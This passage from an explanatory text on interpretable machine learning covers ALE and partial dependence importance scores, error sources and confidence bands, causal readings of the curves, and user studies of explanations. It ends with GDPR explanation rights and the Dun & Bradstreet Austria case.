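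### An importance score from ALE paths

Zhu and Apley's own solution, published in December 2025, is a pair of scores based on ALE. The main score is the variance of the ALE curve. The total score uses the same differences between the edges of each bin, but doesn't average them:

1. Compute the difference in predictions across the bin for every case, as for an ALE curve.
2. Link one difference from each bin into a path that runs across the whole range of the feature. With 100 cases per bin, there are 100 paths.
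3. Add up the differences along each path to get a curve, and shift all the curves so that they meet at zero at a common point.
4. Take the variance over all the curves and all the cases' values of the feature.

If the feature doesn't interact with any other, every case in a bin has the same difference, all the paths give the same curve, and the total score equals the main score. Otherwise the total score is larger. For Goldstein's X2, half the paths rise with a slope of 5 and half fall with a slope of −5, so the main score is 0 and the total score is 25/3. These scores equal the numerators of X2's first-order and total Sobol indices.

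The scores differ from Sobol indices when features are correlated. In the linear example, both ALE scores for x1 are β1², whatever the correlation. As a result, the scores no longer divide up the variance of the prediction. When ρ is 0.9, they add up to 2.25, while the variance is 4.05.

Zhu and Apley defend this choice with an example in which x1 and x2 have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. Their contributions almost cancel in the data, so scores that added up to the variance would be close to zero for both, even though changing either alone would change the prediction. This argument is sound for judging how the model responds to x1. But like the derivative-based score in the previous section, the result doesn't show what x1 adds once x2 is known, which the Sobol total index measures.

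The result of step 2 depends on how the program links the differences. The simpler version links the smallest difference from each bin, then the second smallest, and so on. When a model's predictions jump around, as a random forest's do, this links differences that are high by chance with each other, and likewise those that are low by chance, which exaggerates the interaction. The other version links differences from similar cases. It repeatedly splits the cases in every bin at the median of another feature, each time choosing the feature that makes the differences in the two halves least alike.

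Zhu and Apley tested both on 10,000 simulated cases in which x1 and x2 interact, x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9, and x4 has no effect. The table gives the square roots of the total scores. The expected values follow from the variances in the true formula.

| Feature | Expected | Neural network, similar cases linked | Random forest, ranked differences linked | Random forest, similar cases linked |
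|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 1.69 |
| x2 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 2.14 | 1.65 |
| x3 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| x4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Linking similar cases removed most of the exaggeration. For the same forest, Shapley values that ignore the dependence between features ranked x3 first, ahead of x1 and x2, even though the forest predicted about as accurately as the network. These Shapley values use predictions far from the data, where the forest was much less accurate.

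A smaller test used 100 neural networks, each trained on a sample of 200 cases with two closely correlated features of nearly equal importance. The ALE and Shapley scores were both about right on average, but the Shapley scores varied more from network to network. In the worst case, the Shapley scores were 0.689 and 0.005 for the two features, compared with ALE scores of 0.202 and 0.379. The ALE scores are also faster to compute. On a laptop, the version of ALE that links similar cases took about three seconds per feature, while the Shapley values took between 12 and 40 minutes.

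Zhu and Apley also returned to the Washington bike rentals, this time with a neural network that predicts the logarithm of the number of rentals. The working-day feature has a main score of only 0.09 but a total score of 0.56 (again as square roots), second only to the hour. The scores differ because predicted rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours only on working days, as a two-feature ALE plot shows.

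The score of 0.56 depends on predictions for days that cannot exist. The data define a working day as any day that is not a weekend or a holiday, and the network also receives the day of the week and whether the day is a holiday. One of the two copies of each case must therefore have the wrong value, such as a Tuesday that is neither a holiday nor a working day. Narrow bins can't fix this because a feature with two values has no intermediate steps.

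Herbinger and colleagues provide better evidence for the same interaction, using another model of bike rentals. They vary the hour, leave the type of day as recorded, and draw separate curves for working days and other days. The curves have clearly different shapes, and none of them relies on predictions for impossible days.

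## How accurate the curves are, and when they show causes

Analysts often use a model's curve to learn how the outcome itself depends on a feature. The ideal curve would come from the true function, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], which gives the average outcome for every combination of feature values. But analysts have only a model that approximates this function and a limited number of cases to average over. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) works out what makes the resulting curve differ from the ideal one.

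### Four sources of error

Suppose an analyst could repeat the whole process many times, each time collecting new data, training a new model and drawing a new curve. At any value of x1, the mean squared error of the curve would be

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the average error of the models that the learning algorithm produces. If they tend to predict too much at a certain income, their PD curves are too high there, by the same error averaged over the other features.
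- Estimation bias is a systematic difference between the computed curve and the model's exact curve. For PD it is zero if the analyst averages over holdout data, meaning cases that played no part in training. It may not be zero for training cases, because the model has adapted to them.
- Model variance comes from differences between models trained on different samples. For PD on holdout data, it is at most the average variance of the single predictions, because averaging smooths out some of the differences.
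- Estimation variance comes from averaging over a limited number of cases instead of the whole population.

The size of the estimation variance follows from the definition of PD as a mean. At a given x1, the estimate is the mean height of n individual curves. The cases are independent, so the variance of this mean is the variance of a single height divided by n:

estimation variance = (1/n) × Var[f(x1, X_others)]

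Using four times as many cases therefore halves the typical error from this source.

If the model is additive, the individual curves differ only in height, so they coincide once the analyst centres them by subtracting each curve's own mean. This removes all the variance between cases, so the centred partial dependence (PD) curve is the same however many cases are averaged, even if there is only one.

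If the feature interacts with others, the centred curves differ from one another. In Goldstein's example, the centred curves for X2 are at +5 or −5 when X2 = 1, so their variance there is 25. The standard error of the estimated curve at that point is 0.5 with 100 cases and 0.05 with 10,000.

ALE needs more data than PD because each step of the curve uses only the cases in one bin. If n cases are spread evenly over K bins, each average uses n/K of them, and its variance is proportional to K/n. In a smooth model, narrower bins also make the differences in prediction smaller, which offsets the loss of cases. A tree model's predictions change in jumps, which don't shrink as the bins get narrower. Bin width and empty bins are also sources of estimation bias, even with holdout data. As with PD, the estimation variance is zero if the feature has no interactions, provided every bin contains at least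 one case.

### Training data, holdout data and cross-validation

Practitioners disagree about which cases to average over. Some prefer the training data because there are more of them, and others prefer holdout data in case the model has overfitted. Heiß and colleagues compared the options on simulated data, where they knew the true function. They used three formulas with four to seven features, two of which had no effect on the outcome, and drew either 1,250 or 10,000 cases. On these they trained boosted trees and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs. They tuned one version of each model to predict new cases well and deliberately overfitted another. Then they drew the curves in three ways:

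- Train the model on all the cases and average over the same cases.
- Train it on 80 percent of the cases and average over the other 20 percent.
- Use five-fold cross-validation: train five models, each on a different 80 percent, average each one over the cases it has not seen, and take the mean of the five curves.

They repeated everything 30 times with new data. Averaging over the training data caused no noticeable bias in the PD curves, even for the overfitted models. The small size of the holdout set did more harm. The table gives the variances for the tuned boosted trees with 1,250 cases, for a feature that interacts with another:

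| Cases averaged over | PD, model variance | PD, estimation variance | ALE, model variance | ALE, estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (1,250) | 0.0209 | 0.0008 | 0.0229 | 0.0108 |
| Holdout data (250) | 0.0241 | 0.0039 | 0.0200 | 0.0737 |
| Cross-validation | 0.0182 | 0.0008 | 0.0147 | 0.0152 |

Most of the variance of the partial dependence (PD) curve comes from the model, so the choice of cases used to compute the curve matters little. For accumulated local effects (ALE), using the holdout set raised the estimation variance almost sevenfold, because 250 cases spread over about 100 bins leave only two or three cases in each.

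Cross-validation reduces model variance because the mean of five models varies less than a single model. The reduction was largest for overfitted models. For the overfitted version of the same trees, the total variance of the PD curve was 0.086 with the training data and 0.046 with cross-validation. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe in practice and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when a model may have overfitted. Their simulations had at most seven features and two kinds of model, so the advice is less certain for a neural network with hundreds of features.

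Model bias was by far the largest source of error in one of their tests, and none of the three methods removes it. The test used the formula x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2, where x1 and x2 average zero and have a correlation of 0.9. The exact centred PD curve for x1 is a straight line with a slope of 1. With 1,250 cases and a holdout set, the tuned trees' curve had a mean squared error of 0.30, of which 0.29 was squared bias. The typical error was therefore about 0.55. With 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was still 0.18, nearly all of it from bias. The tuned GAM's error with 1,250 cases was only 0.009.

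Extrapolation is the likely reason, because x1 and x2 are so closely correlated. The trees' predictions level off outside the data, while the smooth surfaces of a GAM happen to suit this formula. With 1,250 cases, the ALE curve of the same trees had an error of 0.047 against the exact ALE curve.

### Confidence bands

Outside simulations nobody knows the true function, so analysts can't measure the bias. They can estimate the variance by resampling and draw it as a confidence band around the curve. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, describes how to do this for ALE with the bootstrap:

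1. Fix the bins using the full dataset. If each sample had its own bins, the curves could not be combined.
2. Create a new dataset of the same size by drawing rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the ALE curve on the new dataset, using either the original model or a new model trained on that dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
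5. At each bin edge, mark the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the values.

The band covers only estimation variance if step 3 uses the original model, but also covers model variance if it uses retrained models. Neither version covers bias, so a narrow band can miss the true curve. The 95 percent applies to each point separately, and the chance that the whole curve lies inside the band is usually lower.

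Okoli compares bands from a fixed model with bands from retrained models, using a GAM that predicts the average mathematics scores of 160 schools. The bands from retrained models are generally much wider, so keeping the model fixed greatly overstates how reliable the curves are. Okoli considers a fixed model acceptable for large datasets if the analyst has already validated the model on separate data. That is reasonable when the curve only has to describe that model. For claims about the outcome, a fixed-model band leaves out model variance, which was the larger part of the PD variance in Heiß's simulation.

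A curve can also look meaningful by chance. Okoli added a feature made of random numbers to the school data, and its curve, averaged over the retrained models, ran from 1.4 points below the median score to 1.5 points above it. As a baseline, Okoli's software computes ALE curves for many random features and finds the range within which 95 percent of them stay. An effect counts as meaningful only where its confidence band lies entirely outside this range. The curve for a school's average socioeconomic status rises from about 6 points to about 15, but the band overlaps the range for random features for the middle 127 of the 160 schools, so the evidence for an effect comes mainly from the schools with the lowest and highest status.

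For partial dependence (PD), *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes a similar method. The analyst trains several models, averages their curves and uses the t-distribution to compute a band around the average. The band shows how precisely the analyst has estimated the learning algorithm's average curve. If the algorithm is biased, training more models narrows the band but doesn't move it closer to the true curve.

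### When the data or the model changes

A bank may compute a curve on this year's customers and use it to describe next year's. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove limits on how far a curve can move when the data change but the model stays the same. For PD at any value of the feature,

|PD − PD′| ≤ 2B × d(P, P′)

where B is the largest absolute value that the model can predict. The distance d compares the old and new distributions of the other features. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

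One example is a model that predicts 1 if x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the share of cases with a positive x2 rises from 50 to 80 percent, the model's partial dependence (PD) for a positive x1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

For predicted probabilities, B is 1, and the limit can be halved because the predictions lie between 0 and 1 rather than between −1 and 1. Even the halved limit is of little use with many features. If 19 independent, normally distributed features each shift by half a standard deviation, d is about 0.72, so a probability curve could move by about 0.72 and still be within the limit.

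The limit on ALE's error depends on the model's steepest slope instead of its largest prediction. It grows from left to right along the curve because ALE adds up its steps, and the possible errors add up too. The limit doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no steepest slope.

Baniecki and colleagues also give limits on how far each curve can move when the model changes but the data stay the same. The PD curve can move by at most the largest difference between the two models' predictions at any combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. The limit for the marginal plot counts only differences at possible combinations. For ALE, the limit depends on differences in slope, so two models with almost equal predictions can still have different ALE curves.

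Researchers changed the data for a neural network that predicts diabetes, choosing the changes to move the curves as far as possible. In most cases the curves moved drastically. The curves for a network trained on simulated data were often hard to move much. Partial dependence plots were more stable on average than marginal plots.

Baniecki and colleagues then added random noise to the weights of neural networks on six datasets, one layer after another. The PD curves and marginal plots changed considerably, but the ALE curves often changed much less. They count this against ALE, because a curve that hardly changes when the model becomes much worse describes the model poorly.

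*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) draws a PD curve for every model in a Rashomon set, a collection of models that predict about equally well. Where the curves diverge, the data don't determine the effect. The paper treats agreement as strong evidence of a stable relationship in the world. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a bias, which can happen because they all learn from the same data and may all lack the same important feature.

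Someone can also deliberately build a model that discriminates but looks neutral in a PD plot, as *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) warns.

### Partial dependence as a causal effect

Even an exact curve for the true function doesn't necessarily show what would happen if someone changed the feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain when it does. They point out that PD has the same form as the back-door adjustment, a formula for causal effects that Judea Pearl published in 1993:

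E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = E[m(x1, C)]

The left side is the average outcome if someone sets X1 to x1 for everybody. On the right, m is the true function, C is a set of other variables, and the average runs over the distribution of C in the whole population. If C consists of all the other features in the model, and the model is close to m, the right side is the PD curve.

The formula is valid if C meets two conditions, which Pearl calls the back-door criterion:

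- C contains no effects of X1, whether direct or indirect.
- C blocks every back-door path between X1 and the outcome. A back-door path is a chain of causal links that begins with an arrow pointing into X1. The usual example is a common cause of X1 and the outcome, and holding the common cause fixed blocks the path.

Adding more features doesn't always help. If two variables both affect a third, holding the third fixed creates an association between them, which can open a blocked path. This is how the best-fitting regression in the earlier blood-pressure simulation got the direction of the drug's effect wrong.

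Suppose half of a city's districts are industrial and half are residential. Industry causes pollution, so 80 percent of the industrial districts have polluted air, compared with 20 percent of the residential ones. Industry and pollution both lower house prices, and there are no other common causes. A model has learned the true average prices, in thousands of dollars:

| | Clean air | Polluted air |
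|---|---|---|
| Residential | 30 | 25 |
| Industrial | 20 | 15 |

The PD is (30 + 20)/2 = 25 for clean air and (25 + 15)/2 = 20 for polluted air. The difference of 5 is the causal effect of pollution. The conditions hold because industry is the only common cause of pollution and prices, the model includes it, and pollution doesn't turn residential districts into industrial ones.

A marginal plot would give the wrong answer here. Of the districts with polluted air, 80 percent are industrial, so the average price in polluted districts is 17, compared with 28 in districts with clean air. The difference of 11 includes part of the effect of industry.

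Zhao and Hastie apply the same reasoning to the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the Boston housing data. They assume that pollution doesn't affect any other feature and that the other features block all the back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the PD curves of three models estimate the causal effect of pollution on house prices. The curves suggest that prices hardly respond until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. In the random forest, the individual curves all drop at the same concentration.

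Zhao and Hastie say that these assumptions are their subjective judgment and that an unmeasured common cause could still explain the drop. The first assumption is also open to doubt, because pollution may drive wealthier residents away and so raise the percentage of lower-class residents, a feature that the curve holds fixed.

The conditions can be easier to defend when a feature is settled after the others. Zhao and Hastie use a dataset of 39,797 online news articles to estimate how the tone of a title affects how often people share the article. Editors usually settle the title near the end of the publication process, so it is unlikely to have influenced the article's other features. The PD curve suggests an effect of at most 10 percent, while the raw comparison shows differences of up to 30 percent.

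The model must also be accurate, including for combinations of feature values that PD averages over but that are rare or absent in the data. Zhao and Hastie fitted three models to data on 398 types of car and considered the causal conditions met, but the models differ in whether predicted fuel economy rises or falls with acceleration time. Zhao and Hastie recommend using the plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing these with a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

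### When a mediator is held fixed

In the same table of house prices, the PD understates the total effect of industry. It is 27.5 for residential districts and 17.5 for industrial ones, a difference of 10. But turning a residential district into an industrial one would also raise its chance of polluted air from 20 to 80 percent, so the average price would fall by 13, from 29 to 16.

Pollution is a mediator here, a variable through which industry affects prices. It breaks the first of Pearl's conditions because it is an effect of industry. PD holds pollution fixed, so it misses the part of industry's effect that runs through pollution. The difference of 10 is the direct effect, and the difference of 13 is the total effect. The marginal plot shows the total effect correctly in this example because industry and prices have no common cause.

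In real data, a feature's total effect and its effect with the other features held fixed can even have opposite signs. Zhao and Hastie look at the distance from each Boston district to five employment centres. House prices rise with distance in the raw data, and they take this as the total effect, since a district's location is unlikely to be an effect of the other features. The individual curves of a random forest fall with distance, mostly in districts very close to the centres, so reading them as the total effect would give the wrong direction. Zhao and Hastie explain that people will pay more to live near the centre if everything else is equal, but central districts may have more crime, for example.

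The credit model probably has the same problem. A higher income makes it easier to pay on time, so people whose incomes rise may later miss fewer payments. The PD curve for income holds missed payments fixed, so it would understate how much a lasting rise in income improves their scores.

Holding a mediator fixed doesn't always isolate the direct effect either. Suppose some districts lie beside a motorway, which adds to pollution and also affects prices, and the model has no feature for it. Among polluted districts, residential ones are then more likely to lie beside the motorway, because they have less industry to cause their pollution. Comparing industrial and residential districts with the same pollution therefore picks up part of the motorway's effect. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) shows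 when a coefficient in a linear model still has a causal meaning after an analyst adjusts for mediators.

An analyst who knows how the features affect one another can draw a curve that includes those effects. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proposes changing the feature in a causal model, letting the change alter the features that depend on it, and then running the black-box model on the results. In the housing example, this method would change a district from residential to industrial, raise its chance of pollution and find the full drop of 13. Separate plots can show the effect with the mediators held fixed and the effect that runs only through them. The required causal model can be hard to establish in real applications.

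A total effect also depends on what people currently do. Zhao and Hastie recall a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Under hospital policy, these patients went straight to intensive care, and the better care reduced their risk. A falling curve for asthma could therefore have reflected a real causal effect under that policy. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed less care, it would have taken away the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

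## What people learn from the plots

Readers can draw the wrong conclusions from an accurate curve. They may misread the graph, apply an average to their own case, or trust the model more than its track record justifies. Researchers can only find out whether this happens by testing explanations on people, and few controlled studies have tested one-feature curves on their own.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

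Experiments with explanations measure different things, and four are common:

- whether people can predict the model's output for a new case
- whether they can spot the model's errors
- whether they make better decisions with the model's help
- whether they trust the model, which researchers measure with questionnaires or by counting how often people follow its advice

Learning to predict a model's decisions doesn't necessarily help people spot its errors. The credit model from the earlier sections approves applicants with one missed payment if their income is at least 50,000. A loan officer who learns this from the individual curve can predict the model's decision for all such applicants, but she still can't tell which of them will default. To spot the model's errors, she needs information that the model lacks, such as that an applicant is about to lose his job.

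Trusting a model more doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. When there are only two possible answers, an officer who switches from her own answer to the model's either corrects a mistake or makes one. If she switches for 20 applicants and the model is right about ten of them, she follows its advice more often but is right as often as before.

Results are also hard to compare across studies because the tasks differ. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 80 papers, whose tasks range from predicting whether a defendant will reoffend to guessing which foods imaginary aliens prefer. Invented tasks are easy for lay people to understand and for researchers to control, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

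### How hard the curves are to read

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) studied the curves of generalized additive models. Because these models are additive, each curve has the same shape as the feature's PD curve. The researchers recruited 83 people online, gave them five questions about ordinary line graphs, and excluded the 26, almost a third, who got at least one wrong. The results therefore come only from people who had passed this test, and people affected by a decision won't have been screened this way.

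The remaining 57 practised reading values from curves and then rated how much mental effort different curves required, on a scale from 1 to 9. There were 144 curves, with all information about their subject removed. The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

This formula accounts for 86 percent of the variance in the average ratings. In one example, three types of additive model gave curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same feature, and the formula predicts efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. It predicts one person's judgment less reliably. When participants chose the more demanding of two curves, the formula's prediction matched their choice 75 percent of the time and contradicted it 16 percent of the time, with ties in the rest.

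A preliminary analysis found that more participants misread values on curves that were predicted to take more effort to read. This is a drawback of computing a tree model's curve at every split point, because the most accurate curve may also have the most kinks and so be harder to read.

Even experts find interactions hard to read. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that displays them by narrowing the data to smaller subsets, one feature at a time. All the participants in its user study reported high experience with machine learning, and all but one knew PD plots well. They quickly understood the subsets for a single feature but found the display of interaction effects the hardest part.

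### Data scientists looking for errors

*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) contains the most direct test of individual curves. Thirty data-science practitioners, from students to researchers, examined a random forest that predicts whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will develop acute kidney injury. They had to say whether the model's prediction was correct for each of 12 patients, and it was wrong for six patients.

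Participants answered the question three times for each patient, with more information each time. The first screen showed a break-down plot, which divides the prediction among the features. The second added the patient's individual curve for the most important feature, and the third added Shapley values and an individual curve for another feature. The share of correct answers rose from 52.2 percent on the first screen to 65.8 percent on the third. The gain on the second screen was smaller.

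Between the first and third screens, "I don't know" answers fell from 12.8 to 5.2 percent, and wrong answers fell from about 35 to 29 percent. More than half of the gain in correct answers therefore corresponds to the drop in "I don't know" answers.

The curves may not explain all the rest of the improvement. The Shapley values appeared together with the second curve and may also have helped. No comparison group answered three times without seeing the curves, so some participants may have improved because they had another chance to think. The 12 patients were also favourable cases, the ones among 24 that three experts had agreed about most. For one of the 12, participants became less accurate when the first curve appeared. Participants could see PD plots for the two most important features throughout, so the experiment can't show whether those plots helped.

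Even with all the explanations, trained people judged only about two thirds of the predictions correctly, when guessing would get half of them right. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental load of too many explanations.

### Lay people deciding on loans

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested PD plots as part of a larger package. Of the 306 participants, 78 percent had no background in machine learning. Each participant judged ten loan applications alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change the answer. The advice was right 70 percent of the time.

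One group got the advice without any explanation. Another also had a dashboard with five tools: a PD plot, SHAP values, a counterfactual, the path through a decision tree, and a form for changing the applicant's details and rerunning the model. A third could question a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-4 and had access to the same tools. Two more groups used simpler chatbots with fixed menus. The table gives the averages for the first three:

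| | Advice only | Dashboard | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and their own was wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The dashboard made people follow the AI more often, but the increases in correct answers and helpful switches were too small to be statistically significant. The fall in the last row was significant, which means that people with explanations more often gave up a correct answer for bad advice. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In their exploratory analysis, participants who reported a better understanding of the system also tended to rely on it too much.

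People's questionnaire answers changed less than their behaviour. The dashboard group rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the advice-only group did, but did not rate it as significantly more reliable or report significantly higher general trust in it. The GPT-4 group was worse than the other groups that received explanations at naming the features that most affected the AI's advice.

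The experiment can't separate the effect of the PD plot from that of the other four tools, and participants could choose which ones to open. It does show that adding a PD plot to a set of popular explanations was not enough to protect lay people from bad advice.

### Ranges instead of single values

Other experiments test counterfactual explanations, so their results apply to curves only indirectly. A counterfactual usually gives one altered case, such as the same applicant with an income of 50,000. An interval-based counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as any income from 50,000 to 56,000, and every case within those ranges gets the desired result.

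*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two kinds. The 236 participants, recruited online, estimated house prices with help from a random forest, which the instructions called "the AI". Each participant was assigned to one of four groups, although the abstract describes the design as "within-subjects". One group received no explanation, and the others received SHAP scores, single-value counterfactuals or interval-based counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed what would lower the predicted price by 50,000 euros. Depending on the participant, the explanations were presented as sentences, tables or a visual display.

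The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw ten features, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For 20 more, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should make the estimate. In half of these trials, three of the ten features were hidden.

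In the first part, people with interval-based counterfactuals made smaller errors than people with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale, which was statistically significant. The differences for single-value counterfactuals (0.12) and SHAP scores (0.10) were not significant. In the second part, the groups did not differ significantly on either estimate, so the explanations did not measurably help people predict the AI's output.

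In the third part, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations when all the features were visible. The estimated coefficient is 3.989 in log-odds, so a typical participant who would otherwise choose the AI half the time would choose it about 98 percent of the time. The group averages differ by less. When three features were hidden, the difference between the groups disappeared.

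Röber and colleagues overstate their result when they claim in the abstract that interval explanations are clearly superior to the other types. Only the interval group did better than the group without explanations, but the paper also reports that the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, so the difference between 0.16 and 0.12 could easily be due to chance.

They treat the smaller errors in the first part as a sign of better understanding. The ranges may instead have persuaded people to stay closer to the AI's prediction on the screen. This would improve their estimates if the AI was usually the better judge, and participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. It would also explain why the advantage vanished in the second part, where participants couldn't see the prediction. Since the model's accuracy was the same throughout, the experiment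 can't show whether people would have relied on a bad model just as much.

An earlier study of ranges had a weaker comparison. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a test of explanations for large errors in sales forecasts, with 75 people from a retailer and a university. The 44 people who saw explanations had to predict how the model would behave. Röber and colleagues put their average accuracy at about 81 percent. The 31 people in the control group did not get these questions, so nobody knows how well people would have done without the explanations.

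Methods in this field are rarely tested with users. Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 count in which only 7 percent of papers proposing a method for generating counterfactuals included a user evaluation.

### Tools that let the user explore

An interactive tool lets users choose which case and feature to examine, whereas a printed plot shows only what the analyst chose. In He's dashboard, for example, each time users change one feature in the form, they get another point on the applicant's individual curve.

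Schuler (2025), in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*, presents a more elaborate tool called SAInT, which is meant for experts in other fields as well as AI researchers. It requires no programming. A user can:

- load a table of data, and choose the features and the outcome
- train several models, from which the program selects the one with the lowest error
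- see the first-order and total Sobol index of every feature
- click on a case to get its SHAP values or a LIME explanation, which uses a simple model fitted around that case
- remove features that seem unimportant, and train again

The program is fast enough for repeated experiments. With 100,000 cases on a cheap laptop, it trained a boosted tree model in 1.2 seconds and ran the sensitivity analysis in 0.9 seconds.

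Schuler demonstrates the tool on the *Titanic* data, and the example shows how a user could misjudge a feature's importance. Sex and passenger class rank highest in the local explanations for two passengers, a man who died and a woman who survived. But class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard rank highest by Sobol index, and sex is among the less important features.

The likely reason is that the tool turns sex into two columns, one for female and one for male, and the Sobol analysis varies each column independently. This divides the influence of sex between the columns and creates passengers who are both male and female or neither. Schuler acknowledges that correlated features share their influence in this way, and the program warns the user when it detects such features. Schuler's retrained model drops fare and the number of parents or children aboard but keeps sex, which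 a historian who simply followed the ranking might have removed.

Schuler plans a study of SAInT but has not tested it on users. There is no evidence yet that experts without programming skills draw correct conclusions from the tool or notice problems like this one.

### Explanation cards

Training readers is one way to prevent misreadings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider of an explanation should instead have to check which conclusions are valid and write them on a card that accompanies the explanation.

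Their example is a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She decides to save $5,000 a year and apply again in two years. Her plan depends on two assumptions:

- A larger change also works, so a balance of $16,000 would be at least as good.
- The advice stays valid over time, even though she will be 34 and other details may have changed.

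Günther and colleagues think the applicant might also assume that the bank would give similar people similar advice. With a complex model such as a random forest, all three assumptions can be false, and she has no way of knowing.

Her individual curve for the account balance would settle the first one, as long as nothing else changes. If the curve crosses the approval threshold at $14,000 and never falls below it again, any larger balance would also get her approved. The curve can't settle the second, because it is computed with her age fixed at 32.

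Günther and colleagues' second assumption is that there is a range around each feature of the altered record, and that the model approves every record within these ranges. The closest counterfactual often fails this test. In the credit model, it is an income of exactly 50,000, and the model refuses the applicant at anything slightly lower. An income of 55,000 passes, because the model also approves her at 51,000 or 59,000. They prove that the applicant can learn nothing reliable about the model from a counterfactual that fails both this test and a similar one for people like her. It is not enough for her to know that a larger change also works.

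A sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data advises the applicant to open a savings account and increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependents might. The card also says that similar applicants under 26.5 years old are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

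Only that last statement mentions age, so a 26-year-old would have to guess whether the advice will still hold after her next birthday. The card should prevent such guesswork. The guarantees also cover only changes in the applicant's record, so the card may no longer be correct if the bank retrains its model before she reapplies.

A second sample card, for doctors, uses individual curves to check a SHAP dependence plot, which shows the SHAP values for one feature, such as age, across many patients. These values can rise with age even when the model would predict a lower risk for a particular patient if he were older. This happens in one of Günther and colleagues' examples, because the patient's age also affects the SHAP values of his other features. A doctor who sees the rising values may therefore wrongly conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for her patient if he were older.

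To check whether the plot applies beyond this patient, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each, and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two dotted lines around the plot. The doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on predictions for patients like hers only if the lines are close together.

Günther and colleagues have not tested either card on applicants or doctors, and leave this to future work. The loan card uses four paragraphs to give one piece of advice, so a test would have to check whether applicants read to the end as well as whether they understand the card.

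## What the law requires to be explained to the person affected

Explanation cards are only a proposal, but companies in the European Union must already explain some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if the law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic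 involved".

Lawyers disagreed about whether this phrase amounts to a right to an explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the GDPR mentions explanation explicitly only in recital 71, part of its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

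### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose anything more. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

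The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected CK's application, saying the company had already done enough. CK then sued the city. The Vienna court hearing her case noticed that the information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused. In February 2022 it referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which gave its judgment on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the federal court's ruling.

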